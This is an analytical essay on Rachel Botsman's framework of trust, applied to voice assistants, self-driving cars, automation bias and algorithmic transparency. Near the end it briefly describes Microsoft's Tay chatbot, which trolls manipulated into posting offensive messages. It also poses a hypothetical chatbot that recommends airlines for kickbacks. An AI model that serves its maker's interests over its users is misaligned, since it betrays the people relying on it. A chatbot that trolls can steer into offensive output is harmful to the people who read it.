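# Rachel Botsman on trusting bots, algorithms and autonomous machines

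## What Botsman means by trust and a trust leap

Rachel Botsman is a writer and lecturer who studies trust, particularly how technology changes whom and what people rely on. Her first book, *What's Mine Is Yours* (2010), written with Roo Rogers, was about "collaborative consumption", in which people use the internet to rent, lend and swap things that would otherwise stand idle, such as spare rooms and parked cars. In *Who Can You Trust?* (2017) she turned to a question left over from that book, why strangers trusted one another enough to do this, and in the eighth chapter, "In Bots We Trust", she extended the question to machines. According to her website, she was the first Trust Fellow at Oxford University's Saïd Business School, still teaches there, and writes a weekly newsletter, *Rethink*, for more than 85,000 subscribers. Her later work on algorithms and chatbots reuses a few terms from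 the 2017 book and related talks.

### A bridge over a gap

Botsman defines trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". She pictures a gap between a situation that a person knows and feels comfortable in and something untried, such as a stranger, a product or a place. In Futures Podcast's *Trust Shift w/ Rachel Botsman*, an interview about her 2017 book, she called this gap risk and described trust as the bridge across it. So people need trust only where something is uncertain, and the less they know, the more of it they need. For example, leaving a child with a sitter from a website takes a good deal of trust, while leaving the child with a grandmother takes hardly any.

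Botsman arrived at her definition by disagreeing with other people's. In a 2016 talk, published in transcript by DailyGood as *A World Where We Trust Strangers*, she said that most of the hundreds of existing definitions treat trust as an estimate of how likely things are to go right, which makes it sound rational and predictable. In 2024 she told Time that many social scientists equate trust with knowing that another person will do what is expected, but that someone who already knows the outcome doesn't need trust.

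That objection applies more to some definitions than to others. Management researchers often use the 1995 definition by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who describe trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This definition includes an expectation, which is not the same as knowledge, and its central term is vulnerability, which Botsman told the Futures Podcast she had found missing from the literature. Her definition is probably closer to the academic one than she suggests.

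The larger difference is that Botsman's definition doesn't mention another party or a particular action, both of which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman specify. It also includes no test of whether the confidence is deserved, so a gambler who feels sure that his number is due also has a confident relationship with the unknown. She supplies the missing parts elsewhere, where she lists traits that make someone worth trusting and gives a rule to always ask what the trust is for.

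### Taking the leap

Botsman uses the term "trust leap" for when people take a risk to do something new, or to do something in a different way. Her usual example is the first time someone enters card details on a website. In DLD's *Rachel Botsman*, a 2019 interview for a technology conference, she gave a first online date as another example. She also describes wanting to buy a second-hand Peugeot on eBay from a seller called "Invisible Wizard", until her father pointed out that this was probably unwise.

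These examples are trust leaps because each is a first use. The thousandth card payment is not a leap, because paying by card has become a habit. The need for a first leap is also why Botsman ties trust to innovation, since an invention that works still changes nothing if nobody dares to try it.

In *The three steps of building trust in new ideas and businesses*, an extract from the book, Botsman (2017) names three conditions for people to make a trust leap and phrases each as a question a newcomer asks: what is it, what do I gain, and who else is doing it?

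The answer to "what is it?" has to be at least partly familiar. Botsman's example is sushi, which most American diners found puzzling in the 1960s until restaurants put cucumber, avocado and crab into a California roll. She calls this quality "strangely familiar". Airbnb's research director told her that Londoners planning a first stay in New York will often search the site for London, see a house just over the river on the map, and only then understand what the company offers. In Botsman's account, people need to understand what a thing can do for them, but not how it works.

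Botsman draws on the sociologist James Coleman for the question "what do I gain?" He described people as weighing the upsides of trusting against the downsides. This fits poorly with her complaint about definitions that treat trust as risk assessment, since she relies on such an assessment to explain why people take trust leaps.

The answer to "Who else is doing it?" is most persuasive when it is surprising. TransferWise, a company that moves money between countries, won over cautious customers through British pensioners in Spain. The pensioners lost a large share of their income to bank fees, so they had a strong reason to try an unknown start-up. Others reasoned that if pensioners would risk it, it couldn't be so dangerous. Botsman calls people like these pensioners trust influencers.

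All of this advice on getting people over the gap works equally well for products that don't deserve trust. Botsman sees the problem. In *The trust shift*, a Sydney Business Insights podcast interview about the book, she said that technology had produced "trust on speed" and that trust needs a little friction to last. Familiarity carries a similar danger, because a thing may be just as risky after people get used to it. Botsman told Thought Economics that familiarity makes a thing feel less unknown, so the mind decides it needs less trust.

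### Local, institutional, distributed

Botsman places these leaps in a history of three periods. Until the mid-1800s, she says, trust was mostly local. If a villager failed to repay a loan, everyone who might lend to him again knew about it. Then people moved to large cities, dealt with companies that did not know them, and began to rely on contracts, regulation, insurance and brands. This is institutional trust, which flows upward to experts and authorities. The third period is one of distributed trust, which flows sideways to peers, strangers and crowds through platforms such as Airbnb. Older forms survive alongside newer ones. A farming community, for example, may settle some matters by reputation and take others to the town court.

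Brian Martin, in his review *Trusting people and machines*, uses a film to explain the three kinds of trust. Local trust means asking friends whether the film is any good, institutional trust means believing the producers' advertisements, and distributed trust means looking up the audience ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Martin adds that anyone who relies on those ratings also has to assume that the site collects and reports them honestly.

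So there is still an institution in the middle, and "distributed" describes where the recommendations come from better than it describes who holds the power. A reader who commented under DailyGood's transcript in 2017 made the same point about Uber, arguing that passengers trust the company to track the ride, which is different from trusting the stranger who is driving. Botsman partly agrees. She told the Futures Podcast that trust on Airbnb was at first between host and guest, then moved toward the payment and recommendation systems, and later toward the brand, though she insists that guests must still trust the host to describe the place truthfully.

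The periods are also rough (courts, contracts and insurance are all far older than 1850), and the claim that connects them is hard to test. Botsman often says that trust, like energy, changes form and cannot be destroyed. If that were literally true, the trust that banks lost after 2008 would have to turn up somewhere else in the same amount, and nobody has a unit for measuring it. For the decline of institutional trust, Botsman relies on the 2017 Trust Barometer, in which the communications firm Edelman surveyed more than 30,000 people in 28 countries. She later told Accounting and Business (2019) that a trust barometer cannot really work, because "you can't measure a human belief". The shift she describes may well be real, but the growth of Airbnb and Uber shows only that millions of people now do things with strangers that they did not do before, not that they moved their trust over from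 the banks.

In the 2017 book, Botsman includes programs and bots among the things people place distributed trust in. She later gave them their own category, "autosapient trust".

### Climbing the trust stack

Botsman's trust stack describes the order in which people come to trust a new service. They trust the idea first, then the platform or company, and then the other person. She usually explains it with BlaBlaCar, a French service that matches drivers with passengers for long journeys. A passenger has to believe that sharing a car with a stranger is safe and worth trying, then that BlaBlaCar will help if something goes wrong, and then that this driver is all right, judging from reviews and a profile that includes how much the driver likes to talk.

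A protest in London shows why Botsman treats the idea as a separate layer. Taxi associations protested that Uber was unsafe, and according to Botsman, sign-ups rose by 850 per cent within 24 hours. The protesters attacked the company, but they also told Londoners that the idea existed and that people were using it.

The order is less strict than the word "stack" implies. In TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty* (2025), Botsman listed the idea, then the other person, then the platform. The order matters little for car-sharing, where the layers are easy to tell apart, but it matters more when the "other person" is a product of the platform.

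### What makes someone worth trusting

Trust is something people give, and trustworthiness is what would justify giving it. Botsman divides trustworthiness into capability and character, each made up of two traits. Capability consists of competence and reliability. A competent person has the skills, time and resources to do the job, and a reliable one does it consistently. Character consists of integrity and empathy. Integrity means being honest about one's motives and acting in line with them. Empathy, which academic writers usually call benevolence, means caring about the other party's interests.

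Botsman's list varies a little. In Accounting and Business she named "responsiveness" instead of reliability, and in *Build stronger trust on your teams*, an episode of the business podcast Masters of Scale, she included humility among the character traits. She still ranks integrity as the most important trait and considers failures of capability easier to repair. When Samsung's phones overheated, the company could admit the fault and fix it. But improving a product won't solve the problem if customers have concluded that the company doesn't have their interests at heart.

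A story from Botsman's childhood shows that a person can have some of these traits without the others. When she was about five, her parents hired a nanny who was competent, reliable and, Botsman thinks, probably even fond of the children. The nanny was also running a large drugs ring in north London, and used the family car as the getaway vehicle in an armed robbery. Botsman told Sydney Business Insights that her parents believed they had enough information, but had only the illusion of it.

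Botsman calls the cues by which people judge whether someone deserves trust "trust signals". They include an accent, the school someone attended, a mutual acquaintance and star ratings. She considers many of them unreliable because people read them by intuition and rarely check. Misjudgments of capability can at least be corrected, since people can see whether the work gets done. Motives are much harder to observe, which is a problem because integrity is the trait she cares about most.

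### "To do what?"

Botsman told Time that whenever someone asks "do you trust X?", the next question should be "to do what?" She trusts Amazon to deliver her parcels but not to pay its taxes. When she asks audiences to clap for the most trustworthy of Google, Facebook and Amazon, Amazon always wins, and she suspects they are applauding the deliveries. Similarly, a stranger on a bus may be fine to chat with about a book but unsuitable for collecting the children from school.

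Philosophers often make this point by treating trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do C. The rule removes much of the vagueness in Botsman's definition and is perhaps the most useful part of her framework. It also counts against her broader claims, because if general talk about trust is unhelpful, as she says, then so is much of the talk about whether society's trust is moving from institutions to crowds.

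### A first ride in a driverless taxi

A robotaxi ride is a good test of these terms. The example is not Botsman's own, although Botsman says the last layer of the stack may be "a machine or robot".

Many people have not accepted the idea of driverless cars. The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis break through rider resistance as operators vie for dominance* cites a February 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, in which 61 per cent of Americans said they were afraid to travel in a driverless vehicle and 13 per cent said they would trust one. Robotaxi firms were still finding plenty of passengers. Familiarity helps people accept the idea. Boston University's *Robotaxis* describes how its writer ordered a car in San Francisco from Waymo, Google's sister company, and found it just like summoning an Uber. But the car door was locked, and a hotel steward had to cross the street to point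 out the button in the app that opened it.

The company layer looks much the same as for any taxi app. The passenger relies on Waymo to maintain the car and to take responsibility for an accident.

At the last layer, an ordinary ride-hailing app shows the driver's name, photograph and rating, and the driver knows that a bad rating can lose him work. A robotaxi has no driver to rate. Its passenger can still judge its capability by noticing whether it brakes smoothly and stops at red lights, but small oddities are harder to interpret. Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024) describes a passenger whose car signalled a left turn and then did not make it. Human drivers often do this too, as he remarked, but a passenger can guess at a human driver's reason or ask about it.

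A driverless car has no motives of its own that could match or clash with the passenger's, but the company behind it does. The company's engineers decide how cautiously the car drives and what its cameras record. Questions of character, such as integrity and benevolence, are therefore all about the company, whereas an Uber passenger would ask them partly about the driver. This partly merges the top layer of the stack with the one beneath it. Martin notes in his review that once a system seems to work, people forget the designers and trust the technology, so a passenger who has stopped worrying about the car may well have stopped thinking about Waymo too.

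In 2016 Botsman discussed a similar case, the blockchain, which is the shared ledger behind Bitcoin. She said its users would still have to trust the idea and the platform, but no longer the other person "in the traditional sense". In the later Futures Podcast interview, she dismissed the word "trustless" as rubbish because people called for the founders and programmers when such systems failed.

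### The kind of book it is, and how reviewers took it

*Who Can You Trust?* is a synthesis for general readers. Botsman draws on interviews with founders and engineers, company histories, personal anecdotes and other people's studies, and she says the book's central claim began as a hunch. Her profile at Saïd Business School describes her work as distilling complex ideas and research into clear content, which seems right. She presents the trust stack as a pattern she noticed across hundreds of networks and marketplaces, but gives no sample or test that another researcher could repeat.

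Reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called it "absorbing, story-filled", and Kate Wadia, in a *Book review* for a human-resources site, gave it 4.5 out of 5. Twomey, in a *Book review* for a human-resources professional body, drew from it a lesson about staff who are afraid to speak up at work. Martin valued it for making him think in a new direction, about anarchism and government by randomly selected citizens. Kirkus, Twomey and Martin do not examine how precise the framework is, whether its terms are consistent or whether its three periods are historically sound. Botsman's use of terms does change. She told DLD in 2019 that trust is "the currency of interactions", but has since told Thought Economics that it is a belief, not a currency.

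## 2017: letting voice assistants and self-driving cars decide

Botsman argues that for generations people trusted machines only to do what their makers built them for, such as a washing machine to clean clothes or a cash machine to pay out money. Now they also trust machines "to decide what to do and when to do it". This is the central claim of her chapter on bots, and she repeats it in *Co-parenting with Alexa the robot*, a Gulf News reprint of an essay she adapted from the book for the New York Times.

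In her 2025 interview with TED, Botsman used cars to show how people come to trust machines to make decisions. The driver of an ordinary car trusts that it will start and that the indicator light will come on when she presses the switch. If the car helps her park, she begins to trust its judgement of space more than her own. In a fully autonomous car, she has to trust its decisions in dangerous situations. Each step is small, so people can reach the last one without much thought. Botsman told the Futures Podcast that people who let Netflix or Amazon choose for them already trust algorithms to make decisions and are "just not conscious" of it.

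Botsman cares about the difference because intentions are much harder to assess than whether a machine works. A user can easily check whether a car starts, but when a machine makes a choice, the user also has to trust the intentions behind that choice.

The line between doing and deciding is blurry, though. Cash machines have long decided whether to pay out, and Netflix mostly recommends films and lets the viewer choose. A recommendation becomes a decision only when the person stops weighing the alternatives. Whether people stop depends on their habits, and Botsman began with her own daughter's.

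### Three days with Alexa

Botsman introduced her three-year-old, Grace, to an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa. "You can ask it anything you want," she said. Grace gave her name and asked whether it would rain. Over the next hour she requested songs from the film *Sing* and asked what brown horses eat. She also told Alexa to shut up, then looked sheepish and asked her mother whether it was all right to be rude.

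The next morning Grace said hello to Alexa before anyone else and told it to buy her blueberries. She did not know that a shop owned the speaker. Botsman's accounts differ on what happened next. In the essay, Grace could buy things "or at least try to", while in the interview with Sydney Business Insights a massive box of blueberries arrived the following day. On the third day Grace asked Alexa what to do that day, and soon she was asking whether to wear her pink dress or her sparkly one. Botsman felt it was her own job to help her daughter learn to make such choices, and she put the device in the closet.

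Botsman called Alexa "a corporate algorithm in a black box". The dress question worried her partly because of the Echo Look, a $199 device with a voice-controlled camera that Amazon had unveiled that April. Its Style Check feature rated outfits using machine learning and advice from fashion specialists. Amazon also sold clothes, some under its own labels, so it stood to gain when a customer's outfit scored badly.

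The worry is fair for the Echo Look, but Grace was talking to an ordinary Echo, which had no camera. Botsman also doesn't report what Alexa answered or which dress Grace put on. Her experiment therefore shows a child asking a machine to choose for her, but not whether she would have obeyed. Three-year-olds ask everybody questions, and her mother had just told Grace she could ask anything. Three days is also too short to tell a habit from the novelty of a new toy. The blueberries are better evidence, because by the second morning a child who couldn't read had discovered the shopping function without knowing that there was a shop.

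*Alexa*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, describes similar behaviour in other families, with children as young as one talking to smart speakers. Many of the children regard the speakers as magical and bark orders at them.

Some readers drew much larger conclusions from the story. Hibbard (2017), in *Co-Parenting With Alexa*, a letter that the New York Times did not print, predicted that children who ask Alexa what to wear will grow up to ask it whom to vote for. The Frailest Thing's *Growing Up with AI* quotes the philosopher Mark White, who feared that faith in the "wisdom" of technology would lead the next generation to give up more and more choices, and some of their individual identity with them. The blog's writer was less sure about identity, since nobody forms one in isolation from other people and tools. He asked instead which conversations an assistant would displace, and whether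 parents would hand over some of their attentiveness to it. These questions are more useful because researchers could answer them by watching families, whereas Hibbard's prediction would take decades to check.

### The children at MIT

Besides what she observed in her own kitchen, Botsman cites a study at the MIT Media Lab. She writes that 27 children aged 3 to 10 played with Alexa and other devices, and that almost 80 per cent of them thought Alexa would always tell the truth.

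Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017) studied 26 children in *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, four of whom lost focus and did not finish. Botsman's figure of 27 matches an earlier preview, *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys*, in which Druga and Williams called the work an early pilot. The 80 per cent figure does not appear in the text of *Hey Google*, which says only that most participants found the devices trustworthy and gives the breakdown by age and device in charts.

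Even if the figure is right, it comes from very few children. Each child played with two of the four devices for 15 minutes each, then placed stickers beside whichever of two monsters held the opinion the child agreed with. About half the group, roughly thirteen children, would have rated Alexa, so one child changing his answer would have moved the result by about eight percentage points.

The paper also describes children who were more careful than Botsman's summary suggests. Violet, aged seven, tested the devices by asking about sloths, a subject she knew well. She judged Google Home a little smarter because it answered and Alexa didn't. Other children asked a device the same question repeatedly to see whether the answer would change. Botsman attributes the question "What are you?" to younger children who thought the devices were people, but Druga and colleagues attribute it to older children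 who were trying to work out what the devices were.

Older children were, however, less sceptical about Alexa's intelligence. All of those who rated it thought it was smarter than they were, compared with one in five of the three- and four-year-olds. The older children often explained a device's intelligence by its access to information, which is a sensible reason to ask it about horses but not about dresses.

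These answers don't show whether a child will act on a machine's recommendation. The same group came closer to testing this in a later experiment, which MIT Media Lab lists as "My Doll Says It's OK: Voice-Enabled Toy Influences Children's Moral Decisions" (2018).

In 2017 Botsman expected assistants like Alexa to advise her children on dinner, birthday presents, their moods and even whom to date. By the time she spoke to TED in 2025, her worry at home was about her 13-year-old son's phone. He had owned it for six months, and his views had changed in ways she could not trace to his parents. She put this down partly to his age but "definitely" to social content. A social media feed fits her argument about unnoticed decisions better than Alexa does, because Grace had to ask Alexa first.

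### Whom should the car protect?

Botsman told the Futures Podcast that self-driving cars drew attention to the question of a machine's intentions. She described a study in which MIT researchers "programmed the car with different intentions". One car would make the rational choice about whom to kill in an unavoidable crash, and another would always protect its driver. People thought others should have the rational car but preferred to buy the protective one themselves.

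The study Botsman describes closely matches *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. Of the three, only Rahwan worked at MIT. She gets the main result right, but nobody in the study programmed a car. The researchers ran six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States, who read about imaginary crashes and said what they approved of and what they would buy.

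In the first survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

The conflict appeared when participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Most participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring the second kind. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

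The participants earned 25 cents for giving opinions about cars they could not buy. The preference for self-protection also depends on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only one person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people have spent far too long on such puzzles. In *Unexpected consequences of self driving cars*, he blames technologists and "other amateur philosophers", among whom he includes himself. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the situations look unlikely, but argue that programmers still need a rule for them.

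Botsman concludes that passengers must trust carmakers not to program cars in whatever way sells best. Given the surveys, this is more complicated than she allows, because the car that sells best may be the one its passengers want. A company could fully share its customers' interests and still build a car that pedestrians have good reason to fear.

### Too much trust or too little

According to Martin's *Trusting people and machines*, Botsman argues that a self-driving car soon feels safe to the people inside it, and that the lasting problem is drivers who trust it too much. When she wrote the book, many people in the car industry thought instead that the difficulty was persuading people to get in. Virginia Tech's *Learning to trust a self driving car* quotes Chris Rockwell, the head of a design research consultancy, who called psychology "the real hurdle" to adoption. It also cites an earlier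 AAA survey in which only one in four American drivers would trust an autonomous vehicle.

Both can be right, since Rockwell was talking about people who had yet to try the cars and Botsman about people who had grown used to them. But Botsman also made a forecast about the first group. She told Sydney Business Insights that it was "rubbish" to say people wouldn't trust self-driving cars, and that once some took the leap, millions would follow "very very quickly". She was too optimistic about the speed, since most Americans in AAA's 2025 survey were still afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle. She also expected that her children would never learn to drive. Her daughter was 11 in early 2025, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

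The evidence for overtrust is stronger, and most of it comes from partly self-driving cars. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the case of Tesla's Autopilot, which assists with driving but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the system. He wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in messages and calls. The driver who died in the crash had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

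The American road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes. Its initial investigations found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. These figures support Botsman's claim that drivers can become dangerously trusting. They don't show how common the problem is, because they include neither miles driven nor a comparison with drivers of ordinary cars, who can also be distracted by their phones.

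They also reveal little about robotaxis. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch the road, so he can reasonably watch a film. He trusts too much only if he thinks the car is safer than it is, and his inattention doesn't show whether he does. Judging that requires checking the car's crash record.

### "Force that human judgment"

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. One of their examples, which doesn't involve AI, is the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system. 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong.

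Botsman describes the problem, though she doesn't use the term in the Alexa essay or the Futures Podcast interview. Her interviewer had mentioned that IBM's Watson suggested diagnoses, but that IBM insisted a human doctor made the actual diagnosis. "But how do you force that human judgment, right?" she replied. She gave the example of recruiters who buy automated background checks on job applicants. The companies selling the checks say a person must look at the scorecard and consider why an applicant scored badly. But doctors and recruiters want to work efficiently, and approving a score is quicker than questioning it, so a machine that officially only recommends can end up deciding.

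In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update meant to force drivers to pay attention. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still ignore the instructions and some of the new safety features, and by April 2024 the regulator was investigating the update. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand before they rely on a system. At present, a driver may learn about a new capability from an update's release notes, with no test afterwards.

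New Statesman's *How much should we trust technology?* (2021) argues that questioning every technology at every use would leave people mentally exhausted. It opens with its writer's recovery from a head-on collision, after which he kept wondering whether each approaching car would swerve into him. Constant checking also takes time, and a doctor who repeated every diagnosis from scratch would save none by using Watson. It makes more sense to reserve close checking for cases where a mistake would be serious or the machine is known to be weak.

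Botsman thinks people are too quick to be negative about trusting bots. When she raises the idea, she says, people usually respond that robots will take control, and hardly anyone asks how they might improve life. She argues that people often misjudge one another because they rely on the wrong signals or prefer a good story to logic, whereas bots can be "very logical and non-judgmental". She knows this isn't guaranteed, since in the same answer she recommends Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about the harm that biased algorithms do.

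If an algorithm is the better judge, forcing a person to intervene can make the outcome worse. Kahn and colleagues describe one such case, involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system, in which a bias against the automation caused harm. How much human judgment to require therefore depends on whether the person or the machine makes more mistakes at the task, and Botsman doesn't compare the two for her doctors and recruiters.

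## 2017 to 2024: what makes an opaque machine trustworthy

A machine that makes decisions for people may serve someone else's interests, and its users can rarely inspect it to find out. In interviews after the 2017 book, Botsman focused on the people who made the machine rather than the machine itself.

Predictability is enough to make a washing machine trustworthy, but not a machine that makes choices. An assistant that always recommends its maker's shoes is predictable, but its user still needs to know why it recommends them, and that reason lies with the company. In the Futures Podcast interview, Botsman moves from "the intention of a bot" to the intentions of car companies and their engineers.

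She was blunter with Adi Gaskell, an innovation consultant who interviewed her soon after the book came out. Gaskell remarked that people ask for a sense of how algorithms work. "Well, we can't, it's just silly," Botsman replied. She said that human beings make the decisions and can choose to do the right or wrong thing, so trusting the programmers' intentions is "more important than understanding how they work".

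It is harder to say whose intentions count. When Sydney Business Insights brought up German guidelines that would hold the designers and builders of autonomous vehicles responsible for what the vehicles do, Botsman doubted it was that simple and asked whether the creator was the person who programmed the car or BMW. She also admitted she didn't know how anyone could trust the intentions of machines and algorithms. A company may not have a single intention, since its engineers may want another year of testing while its managers want to start selling.

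Botsman's argument is more useful when she discusses incentives. She told Nikki Stefanoff, in *Who Do We Trust Online?*, that regulation was not the only answer, because companies would keep designing apps to make money from their users as long as the incentives stayed the same. Outsiders can often find out how a company earns its money, which is easier than finding out what its engineers intend.

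### The four traits in a machine

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks whether a chatbot recommended an airline because it offered the best deal or because the AI company got a kickback. The example illustrates Botsman's four traits. The chatbot is competent if it finds real flights at the right prices, and reliable if it does so every time. A traveller can check both on the airline's website. Integrity depends on whether the company is honest about how it makes money and whether it ranks the flights in the traveller's interest. Benevolence might mean that the company built the chatbot to warn travellers about a dangerously short connection even if they hadn't asked.

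Benevolence suits this example better than empathy, the word Botsman often uses instead. She explained the difference on the podcast Creator Science when her audiobook *How to Trust and Be Trusted* came out. She said benevolence includes putting "the actions and the structures and the systems in place" to support people. A company can do that through a machine. In 2019 she was sure that a machine could not supply empathy. She told Accounting and Business that customers with a money problem want a human being who understands it, not "Susie Chatbot".

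How much each trait matters depends on the job. Botsman wants a lot of competence but not much empathy from a surgeon, and more empathy from a teacher. By the same reasoning, a route planner needs little besides competence and reliability, while a program that gives savings advice also needs an honest company behind it.

Botsman considers competence and reliability fairly easy to achieve and also "quite easy to trick", but integrity very hard to trick. She said this on the Futures Podcast after the interviewer described a friend who used to check in online at a vegan restaurant while sitting in the pub, in case a health insurer ever looked. She reasons that integrity is tied to intentions, without explaining why that makes it hard to fake. But if intentions are as hard to assess as she says, a dishonest company should find them easy to misrepresent. Her parents' nanny, who dealt drugs, misled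 them about her intentions in person.

A better argument for her view is that integrity costs money. She told Creator Science that many good decisions about trust are decisions not to do something, such as turning down a sponsor whose product wouldn't serve the audience. Refusing kickbacks for ten years is stronger evidence of integrity than writing "we put you first" on a website, which any travel company can do, because a company that was only pretending would have to give up a lot of money.

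Incentives can also partly substitute for good character. Botsman's example is drug dealers on the dark web, who send the right weight and quality because their future income depends on their ratings. In her view, this aligns the seller's intentions with the buyer's. But buyers can rate only what they notice, so a traveller who never sees the cheaper flight may still give the chatbot five stars.

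### The friend who reads her husband's email

Botsman has a friend who says she and her husband have a very trusting relationship. The friend also checks his emails and messages, which she calls transparency. Botsman told the Futures Podcast that people who need complete transparency have "given up on trust".

This follows from her definition of trust, since disclosure shrinks the unknown and so reduces the need for trust. A parent who tracks a child's phone doesn't need to trust the child about where she is. Botsman made the same argument to Time in 2024 about calls to open up algorithms, the media and government. She said such measures reduce the need for trust, and called it a misconception that they increase trust. Similarly, according to a text published by the University of Cambridge, people need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

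But needing less trust is often good. Few airline passengers would give up safety inspections so that they could rely more on trust. Disclosure can also create trust, because people judge what they can't see by what they can. If the friend reads her husband's email for a year and finds only football and dentist's reminders, she may stop checking, and she will have better reason to believe him about the evenings she knows nothing about. Similarly, a carmaker that publishes its crash record, including the bad months, gives people a reason to believe what it says about tests they haven't seen. Botsman thinks companies earn trust by behaving consistently over time, which is hard to do if nobody sees how they behave.

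Her practical objections are stronger. She told Accounting and Business that no company can promise true transparency, so the public gets "surface-level disclosure". She made exceptions for accurate figures on men's and women's pay and for clear terms on bank loans, where people can act on the information. Promises of openness can also backfire, as when a manager promises total transparency but won't say what a colleague's bonus was. Similarly, Botsman told Creator Science that when platforms disclose something about their algorithms, users still don't understand how the algorithms decide and may become more sceptical.

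The People Space's *You can't build trust through transparency*, an article based on Botsman's views, opens with Uber's release of safety reports seven months after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company's chief executive spoke of a "culture of transparency rooted in safety". Botsman says in the article that people who call for radical transparency really want confidence that an organisation's interests fit with society's wellbeing. That may be true of many people, but anyone crossing the road in front of the car would also want to know whether it can detect pedestrians.

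### Do explanations help?

Research partly supports Botsman. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed on whether interpretability, or how well people can follow a system's internal processes, increases trust. They expect it to matter more for a system that recommends whether to grant prisoners parole than for one that makes pictures. Researchers writing for the University of Arizona found that people who admit to using AI at work may be trusted less for it, although that finding is about disclosing the use of a tool, not explaining how the tool works.

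But a useful explanation doesn't have to increase trust, since a clear account of a bad system should reduce it. A good explanation helps people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Asking people how much they trust a system won't show whether an explanation does this, because their answers may not match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

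They also cite an experiment with simulated flight tasks, in which AI recommendations led people to make more errors of both omission and commission than they made without the recommendations. Explanations would be useful if they reduced those errors, but they could also increase them, because a wrong recommendation may be more convincing when it comes with reasons.

### Motives and workings

Botsman's position on opaque systems looks inconsistent. In the essay that Gulf News reprinted, she objected to Alexa as an algorithm "in a black box", yet she thinks it silly to explain algorithms to people. In the same interview with Gaskell, she praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because it lets people question and challenge algorithms that make decisions about them. To challenge a refused loan, a person needs to know something about why the bank's algorithm refused it.

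Botsman's views are more consistent if she wants companies to disclose their motives rather than explain how their machines work. Few parents could follow the machine learning inside the Echo Look, Amazon's outfit-rating camera, but a short label could tell them Amazon's motive, which is to sell clothes. She told Creator Science that people who ask for transparency want to understand why someone made a decision, and that a company that explains this doesn't need to promise full transparency. In the World Economic Forum's *Trust in 2030*, she wrote that children need the skills to analyse whether a helpful bot has an agenda of its own, such as boosting its maker's sales. To do that, a child has to know who made the bot and what the company sells.

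Companies can lie about their motives, so somebody has to check. A researcher could send a shopping assistant the same request a thousand times and count how often the maker's own brand came first. A regulator could demand the company's internal documents, or have specialists examine the ranking system. Most users would never read the results but would still benefit from them, as diners benefit from kitchen inspections. Botsman is probably right that companies shouldn't try to explain their algorithms to everyone. But if nobody outside a company understands its algorithms, users have only the company's word about its intentions.

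Schneier would put such checks into law. He distinguishes trust in a friend, which rests on the friend's intentions, from trust in strangers and organisations, which rests on laws and technologies that constrain them. At a restaurant, he says, he trusts the health codes rather than the cooks and waiters. For AI he wants transparency laws, penalties large enough to change behaviour, and a legal duty on the companies behind personal assistants to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. He argues that these laws should restrict the people and companies that build and control AI, not the AI itself.

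This would avoid much of Botsman's difficulty, because a traveller would have less need to guess at a chatbot company's motives if kickbacks were illegal and regulators caught the companies that took them. Botsman doesn't reject rules. In *In algorithms we trust*, an article about her ideas, she says that platforms should invent tools to prevent harm and be there when things go wrong. She told Time that society needs both guardrails and integrity, because regulation doesn't always restore people's confidence. Integrity matters most where the rules leave a company some choice, but even there a legal duty to users would change the incentives that she thinks regulation leaves unchanged.

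### Good intentions, bad results

Even honest makers can build a machine that behaves badly. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust* describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 as a friendly companion. Microsoft meant Tay to get smarter by learning from its conversations, and had already run a similar bot in China with millions of users. Trolls quickly manipulated Tay into posting offensive messages.

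Botsman could call this a failure of competence, which her four traits cover. But it counts against her claim that the programmers' intentions matter more than understanding how an algorithm works. Someone might have guessed what would happen from knowing that Tay learned from strangers on Twitter, but not from knowing only that Microsoft meant well. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, list the gap between designers' interests and those of the people affected as one source of distrust. They also list faulty data and the lack of a correct answer against which to measure a system's results, problems that good intentions do not fix.

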